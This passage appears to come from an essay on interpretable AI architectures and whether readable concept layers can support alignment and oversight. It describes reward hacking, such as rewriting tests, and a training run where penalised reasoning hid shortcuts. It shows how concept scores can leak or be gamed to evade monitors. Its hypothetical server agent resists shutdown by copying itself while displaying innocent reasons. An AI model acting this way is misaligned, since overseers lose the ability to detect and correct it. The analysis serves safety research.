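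The side channel could also carry the topic, which would make the named concepts irrelevant. To prevent this, a small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed numbers during training, while the side channel learns to make those predictions uninformative. This removes information that a linear classifier can find, but more complex patterns could remain.

The researchers tested the concepts by turning one up, turning the others off and checking whether the generated text matched it. The table gives the success rate in per cent and the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens are under an ordinary Llama 3. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

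| Texts | Success, ordinary training | Success, with the classifier | Perplexity, black box | Perplexity, with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 57 | 82 | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 69 | 95 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 52 | 85 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 21 | 76 | 41.5 | 37.6 |

The classifier greatly increased the named concepts' control over the text, which was slight without it. But the model with the classifier had higher perplexity than the black box on three of the four datasets, and almost twice as high on Yelp reviews. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500, but a doubling means that the judging model gave the typical token half the probability. The figures can't be converted into compute, because they describe text the models wrote themselves, and repetitive text can have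 low perplexity.

Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but only because Llama 3 was already pretrained. As with the wrapped racing agents, nearly all the skill came from an existing black box.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B from the start of pretraining. The model has about 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in hidden tokens within a block of text in any order instead of writing strictly from left to right.

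Just before the output layer, the model has a list of numbers h for each token. The concept layer splits this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from known concepts, which have names such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or "sarcasm". The second, u, comes from discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 known and 100,000 discovered concepts. An automatic annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with the known concepts.

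The output layer is linear, so a token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. At most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token. If the model writes "risk" in an answer about investing, a reader can see how much of that token's logit came from the concept "Investing and Capital Markets" and how much came from the residual.

However, this layer passes all the information in h on to the output, so it is not a bottleneck in the sense used for birds and X-rays. The residual is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to h. Training only discourages the model from relying on the residual, by randomly dropping 10% of it, and later 30%. Guide Labs tried removing the residual from a smaller model, but capability fell so much that they kept it.

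To measure how much the concepts matter, Guide Labs adds up the absolute values of all the contributions and calculates the share that comes from concepts. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% and the residual for 12.4%. The concept figure combines known and discovered concepts, so the share from concepts that people named in advance must be smaller. Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If known concepts add 5 points to a token's logit, discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1.4, the concepts' share is 9 out of 10.4, or 87%, even though the residual supplies more than half of the final logit of 2.4.

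A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model appear interpretable without the concepts causally affecting its decisions. Each logit is an exact sum that includes the concepts' contributions, so changing a contribution must change the logit, which partly answers the objection. But the scores can still leak, and Guide Labs accepts that a "sports" score could also carry information about gender. To limit this, Guide Labs replaced many of the predicted scores with the labels early in training, much as independent training does, but by the end the model used only its own predictions. A penalty also discourages overlap between known and discovered concepts, though it detects only linear relationships.

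In a more demanding test, called steering, Guide Labs added a concept's list of numbers to the model's earlier layers and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. Steering towards the rest often made the text less fluent. Describing the concept in the prompt balanced relevance and quality better, scoring 1.16 out of 2, compared with 1.02 for steering.

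Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to this kind of steering, which improved the results without reducing its benchmark scores. The improvement makes the concepts more useful as controls, but it is weaker evidence that they explain the model's ordinary output, because the model had to learn to respond to steering separately.

### What Steerling-8B's scores show about cost

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer on the same data, and concluded that the layer reduces capability by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The layer's share of the parameters does shrink, from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

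The fitted curves are less reliable. The concept layer takes up so much of the smallest models that they start with an unusually high loss, which probably makes later progress look fast. Guide Labs warns of this bias. It would explain why the curves predict a large improvement from readability with unlimited compute, where a standard left-to-right model would reach a loss of 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. The experiments give some evidence against a loss penalty that grows with scale, but they do not establish how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

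Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B has a higher average over seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two ordinary models of similar size, with less training compute. It comes within about 10% of the average for a wider group of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are all other developers' models, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of readability. That would require an ordinary model trained in the same way as Steerling-8B.

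These results show that a readable model can be useful, but differences in training data could hide a large loss of capability. Guide Labs chose its main training text because it produced the best benchmark results of the large public collections. A final stage with better data and a revised training method raised the model's average from 32.1% to 42.4%, using about an eighth as many tokens as the main stage. If choices like these can add ten points, a comparison with models trained on other data is weak evidence of how much the concepts reduce its performance.

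The final scores also vary widely by task. Steerling-8B correctly answered 46.4% of the exam questions in MMLU and 44.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but solved only 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval. Current language-model agents depend heavily on writing code, so this is far below what they need. Guide Labs attributes the low programming score to a shortage of code in the training text, not to the concept layer.

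*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a newer text classifier that does not need a list of concepts written in advance. It learns its own concept dimensions at several layers of the network and bases its prediction on summaries of them. This could expose more of the computation than using a single layer near the output, but someone still has to work out what each dimension means.

### Removing most of the connections

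Concept layers don't make the rest of the network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the internal calculations readable too. Their models, built at OpenAI, are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to thousands of others, and each connection has a weight that sets its strength. Gao and colleagues forced most of these weights to zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections for a person to follow.

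After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

The models learned to predict Python code. To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and similar units, that could still do the task. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They counted the connections in the resulting circuit.

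Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

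Freezing everything outside the circuit left performance on the task intact, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it. The explanation of another circuit passed a harder test by predicting mistakes on new inputs. This circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close the wrong number of brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment could also cause an error. Few of the explanations of birds or racing cars have predicted a specific, previously unknown failure.

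### Limits and cost of sparse models

The researchers explained only three circuits in detail. They chose ones that looked simple, and explaining each took about a day. Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the model. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to other parts, and some units left out of the description add another 1,217. Some units also carry information in the exact size of their values, not just in whether they are on or off, as graded concept scores can.

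Freezing units at their averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test would swap each supposedly irrelevant value for one from another text, and each relevant value for one that supposedly means the same thing. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully pass this stricter test.

Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Skipping the zeros saves little time because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a common AI chip, the units that multiply these blocks can perform about 16 times as many operations per second as the more flexible units that could skip individual zeros. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but the researchers expect them never to match ordinary ones.

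Removing more weights from a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because more connections are possible. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Steerling-8B has more than a hundred times that many parameters.

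To avoid this drawback, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on colons and line breaks. The bridges could help people study efficient models, but the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation that might misdescribe the model in use.

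*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up paper, suggests that the readable part extends beyond a few chosen tasks. It tested single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model and in a model trained on simple stories, and found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. Even explaining every weight would not explain how millions of them work together.

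### Changing how neurons respond

An earlier attempt at Anthropic, described in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), appeared to make neurons more readable with almost no loss of capability. It started from the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

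To discourage this, they changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. The layer multiplies each input by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron stays almost unchanged. Inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1), which spread a feature over four neurons, shrink to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

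The new function alone made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. A model using it would therefore have to be about 1.4 to 2 times as large as an ordinary one to match its performance, with a similar increase in compute per token. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. With this step, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training was less than 1% slower.

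Evaluators measured readability by examining each neuron for a minute or two, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the cases in which it responded most strongly. In most models, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 tested in each version, which could easily be chance.

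Unfortunately, performance probably fell so little because features that the new function had suppressed could still reach later layers. Layer normalisation enlarges small outputs again when the whole list is small. One researcher examined about a thousand responses of a neuron that seemed to represent the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak responses included many more unrelated words. This check was informal, and the researcher knew which responses were which, but the result fits with performance recovering once small signals could pass through.

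Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure, since a neuron can have one meaning when it responds strongly and several when it responds weakly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) instead used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained model. Special training may also matter less than it seemed, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the calculations of ordinary language models can be described as compactly with neurons as with such extracted features.

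### How the costs compare

The penalty for readability depends largely on how much information can bypass the readable part of the model. Softmax linear units carry almost no penalty when small signals can pass through, but models using them must be up to twice as large when those signals cannot. Steerling-8B is competitive with a residual but much weaker without one. Weight-sparse models have no comparable route around their connections, and their penalty is at least a hundredfold. These results come from different models and tasks, so they are only weak evidence for this pattern.

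A hundredfold increase in training compute would be prohibitive for a large model. Steerling-8B's main training stage took 21 days on 320 graphics processors. If a weight-sparse model of similar ability needed 100 times as much compute, the same stage would take almost six years on those processors, or more than 57 years if it needed 1,000 times as much.

The methods also leave different things unexplained. Steerling-8B shows which concepts contributed to a token at the last step, but not how the earlier layers computed that a concept such as "risk" was relevant. Sparse circuits show such steps in detail, but so far only for simple predictions about Python code. Softmax linear units give some neurons a clear meaning but don't show how those neurons combine.

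The length of an agent's explanation would also be a problem. At up to 160 concepts per token, an agent that wrote 10,000 tokens during a task could produce 1.6 million concept contributions. Guide Labs adds them up over short passages, which makes them easier to read, but a single harmful choice within a passage could be hard to see in the total. The tests of these models cover prediction, classification, exam questions and short pieces of writing, so they do not show whether a reader could find such a choice in a long task.

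## Can alignment be built into the architecture this way?

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, whether or not it is competent enough to succeed. Developers can train a system to behave well and test the result, but good behaviour in tests does not reveal the reasons behind it. Readable layers suggest a design in which those reasons are always on display. The argument for it has five premises:

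1. Every decision passes through a readable layer.
2. The layer's labels are true, so each score measures what its name says.
3. Nothing else that matters to the decision gets through.
4. The concepts that would reveal a bad aim are in the layer's vocabulary.
5. The layer costs little enough that developers accept it.

If all five are true, overseers can see what the system pursues and correct it.

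Designers can build a network so that every output must pass through the interpretable layer, as they do in prototype racing agents and yes-or-no concept models. In a racing agent, a single output can be a complete decision, such as braking. A language-model agent may write dozens of tokens to delete a folder, and the network may have selected that action much earlier. A concept layer just before the output shows what contributed to each token, so it shows the choice to delete the folder only through its effects on individual words.

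True labels are harder to guarantee. Most prototype classifiers lost much of their accuracy in the isolation audit, so the parts they highlighted were not the real source of the evidence. Named concepts do better where people can supply reliable labels, as with wing colours, but aims are much harder to label. Training a score for "intends to mislead the user" would require annotators to mark examples, and they can see false statements but not intentions. The score might detect only the false statements that annotators notice. It would then stay low for answers subtle enough to fool them, even though those are the answers for which an overseer most needs the score.

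### Training pressure

Training for performance can lead a model to pass hidden information through a readable layer, even when the layer's labels are accurate. The X-ray models leaked because extra information in the concept scores improved their answers. Training that penalises what the layer shows creates a more direct pressure to hide information.

Google measured this effect in written reasoning, the text that many language models produce before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

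Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, wording related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, so that the model took 100 at the start and 126 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was taking about 10% fewer, when it was taking 26% more.

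In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The effect was measured in one small run, so its size may differ in other models.

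A language model can use a shortcut without writing it down, because its answer depends on internal activations as well as on the text of its reasoning. In a strict concept bottleneck, the answer depends only on the concept scores, so a shortcut cannot affect the answer without changing at least one score. The changed score can still be for an unrelated concept, and the change may be only a few hundredths.

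The causes of hidden information also differ. Text can express any thought, and the model in the comparable run kept mentioning its shortcuts when it wasn't penalized for doing so. Because a short list of concepts can express so little, ordinary training for accuracy can be enough to make it leak.

Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control its written reasoning better than any current model can, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not yet exist. A developer may therefore rely on a model's written reasoning without knowing how easily the model can shape it.

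Concept scores could become misleading in the same way if developers trained against them. Suppose a coding agent has a score p, between 0 and 1, for "rewrites the tests". Rewriting them earns one extra point of reward, and the developers subtract 2p. If p is correctly 1 when the agent cheats, the agent loses a point overall, so training favours honest work. If p is only 0.1 when it cheats, the agent gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points.

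Concept labels can remove this incentive. Under the usual penalty of −log p, an agent that gives a score of 0.1 to something that is happening loses 2.30 points, far more than it gains. But if people label only one situation in twenty, the average loss is about 0.12 points, and cheating with a false score still gains about 0.7 points. Labels therefore protect the score only if people check often enough and notice the cheating. Developers can avoid this pressure by using the scores only to monitor the agent, but then they can't use the scores to train bad aims away.

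### Aims that are not on the list

An overseer can read only the properties that someone put on the list. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) warn of the same limit for features extracted from ordinary networks, where too narrow a set may never represent an unsafe feature. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete lists the normal case for concept models, partly because designers can't easily identify in advance every concept that future tasks will need. Bird guides already describe the marks that separate species, but nobody has a comparable guide to the aims that an AI system might acquire.

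A language model can write a longer list of concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that such methods work only for concepts that people can express in ordinary language and that the labelling model can recognise. A new kind of misbehaviour may meet neither condition.

A missing concept can matter even in a strict bottleneck, because an agent can pursue an aim that has no score of its own. The output layer receives only the concept scores, which usually describe the situation, and the aim lies in how that layer turns them into actions. The Pong agent that watched its opponent had no concept called "exploit the opponent's habits", and every score it displayed was true. Its designers found the problem by reading the decision tree, which would have been much harder if a large neural network had chosen the actions.

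A hypothetical agent manages a company's servers and has learned to avoid being switched off. On Monday it postpones an update, and the display shows "many users active". On Tuesday it copies itself to another machine, and the display shows "backup is old". Both statements are true and would be acceptable reasons. The agent's aim to stay on is visible only in the pattern of decisions, which no single score measures. An overseer could investigate by marking the backup as recent in a simulation. If the agent copied itself anyway and the display showed a different concept, the old backup was not the whole reason.

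If a model discovers its own concepts, as Steerling-8B did for most of its list, its designers don't have to foresee them all. Someone still has to recognise what each discovered concept means, and an aim that nobody expected is likely to be among the hardest to name. Letting information bypass the named concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga defends as benign leakage, can restore the accuracy lost to an incomplete list, but an unlisted aim could also influence the output this way.

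Ladner and Althoff suggest that if a set of features still reproduces the network badly after further training, the list is probably too short. A large drop in a concept model's accuracy when its unnamed path is removed is a similar warning. Neither sign identifies the missing concept, and a dangerous aim that affects one decision in 100,000 would barely change either measurement.

### The alignment tax

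Developers also have to be willing to use the readable design. The alignment tax is what they give up by insisting on an aligned system instead of the most capable one they could build. Wiktionary traces the term's first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) estimated how much alignment would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks. He thought a careful project would probably take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner, even with the same ideas and computing power. He expected some of this delay because parts of the system would have to be transparent, so developers couldn't simply use an enormous neural network there. The capability tax of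 a readable layer also comes from requiring transparency.

Competition can lead a company to abandon a readable design even if the design makes its product only moderately less capable. Suppose two companies have equal budgets and only the first spends part of its budget on readability. The second has the more capable product, wins more customers and can spend more on its next model. The first company may then drop the readable layer to keep up, even if its managers believe the layer makes the product safer.

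markovial and Dakara describe two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment removes all of a system's performance, developers must either deploy an unaligned one or get no benefit from AI. Between these extremes, a developer can think of the tax as a delay. If a company's compute doubled every year, a readable model that needed twice as much compute would arrive a year late. A weight-sparse language model, which needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, would arrive roughly six and a half to ten years late.

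The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* describes Christiano's two responses to the tax. One is to find ways to pay it, for example by persuading developers to pay it or helping them coordinate so that their competitors pay it too. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

Readable architectures are meant to reduce the alignment tax, and for small classifiers and game agents they often do. In language models, the designs that lose little capability let a lot of unnamed information reach the output. Making a readable layer capable enough for developers to use can therefore undermine the guarantee that only named information gets through.

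Readability can also have commercial benefits that offset some of its drawbacks. The Pong agent's designers removed its shortcut without lowering its score, and a company that finds such faults early may save money. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study valued explanations they had struggled to use, so customers may pay for readability whether or not it makes a system safer. A developer competing for those customers would have more reason to make explanations convincing than to make them faithful.

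### Reading ordinary networks instead

Giving up capability for an interpretable design is hard to justify if people can interpret ordinary networks well enough. The usual way to interpret them is to train a separate model, such as a sparse autoencoder, whose features are easier to name than the network's own activations. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are in five families of small open language models. They also tested transcoders, which reproduce what one block of the network computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

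In one example, the strongest features for a sentence were about growing a pathogen, so an auditor relying on them would have blocked the request. After a small paraphrase that kept the meaning, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and the auditor would have allowed it.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so 14 shared features give 14/26, or 0.54. Replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.79 (about 11 to 18 shared features), depending on the model and the stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.13 to 0.54 (about 5 to 14 features). Other paraphrases could reduce the overlap further, so these figures are upper limits on how much survives.

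The features may change because the stand-in is wrong or because the network itself responds differently. To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which proves a limit for every point in a region instead of testing a sample. For a region around each sentence's internal numbers, the software finds a limit, δ, on how much any number in the stand-in's output can differ from the true one. This limit was substantial in every layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and larger in later layers.

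Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders to reduce this gap cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive. They attribute this mainly to the model, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change when the computation changes. A built-in concept layer would remove the gap between the stand-in and the model, but swapping in a synonym could still change the layer's scores if the encoder beneath it is unstable.

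Recent work suggests that people may not need a stand-in. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that ordinary neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these units have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

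The essay also reports a case in which readability seems to have come without a tradeoff. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. After that, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before a reader may ignore it.

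Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute to texts on unrelated subjects. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a text about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its output has a simple description, but an auditor who saw only "John" would not know which subject the text was about.

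How much of a network a person would have to read is less clear. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a vague description can be enough to rule out random text.

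Tigges and colleagues consider the 2.9% rise in loss modest, but on Guide Labs' curve for ordinary models, offsetting it would take roughly 60% more compute. One can read the strong activations without removing the weak ones, but the weak ones then form an unread remainder that can still affect the output, like Steerling-8B's residual.

Larger models also give an overseer more to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise and counted how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, a person could not read them all for a single token. Software would have to choose which ones to show, and the overseer would depend on that choice.

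Neurons are already useful for some safety work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped show that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead. As in Google's training run, pressure to change what a model displayed did not reliably make the same change inside the model.

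These findings weaken the case for sacrificing capability to get a readable architecture, especially if ordinary improvements also make networks easier to read. But they don't give overseers a guarantee, because even a good description of a neuron only summarizes the cases someone examined. A designer who asks developers to accept lower capability therefore has to offer something that can be proved about every decision.

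### What partial guarantees could offer

If the output layer adds up contributions, software can calculate exactly how much of each decision came from named concepts and how much came from everything else. Suppose an office agent scores "send the payment" at 2.4, with 1.0 from named concepts and 1.4 from an unnamed path. It scores "ask a person" at 1.5, all from named concepts. The agent would send the payment, but without the unnamed path it would have asked a person. A simple rule could hold every payment that depends on the unnamed path until a person reviews it.

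Such a rule turns an occasional audit into a check on every action. If a hidden trigger appears in one situation in 100,000, an audit of 10,000 random situations has only about a 10% chance of including it. The rule would catch the trigger whenever it acted through the unnamed path. The check takes little computation because the software repeats only the final sum, but reviewing the results may take people a lot of time. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the unnamed path decides 2% of them, people would have 200 cases to examine each day. The rule would also miss a trigger that leaks through a named score, so developers would still have to measure leakage.

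If a lending model includes nationality as an editable concept, its owner can set the nationality score to the same value for every applicant. In a strict bottleneck, that score then can't make the model treat two applicants differently. Another score, such as "lives in the city centre", may still carry information about nationality, either through leakage or because nationality is correlated with where people live. The owner can test for this by trying to predict nationality from the remaining scores.

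All five premises are easiest to satisfy when the decision is narrow. A developer could leave most of an agent opaque and use a readable gate only to decide whether it may act. For payments, the gate might check whether the amount exceeds a limit, whether the recipient is new and whether a manager has approved the invoice. Ordinary software can read these facts from company records, so no encoder has to estimate them, and yes-or-no values can carry little hidden information.

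The gate would limit what the agent could do without a person's approval, though it would not reveal the agent's goals. Its designers would still face the vocabulary problem on a smaller scale. For example, an agent could get around a payment limit by splitting one large payment into many small ones, unless the designers had included the total among the quantities the gate checks.
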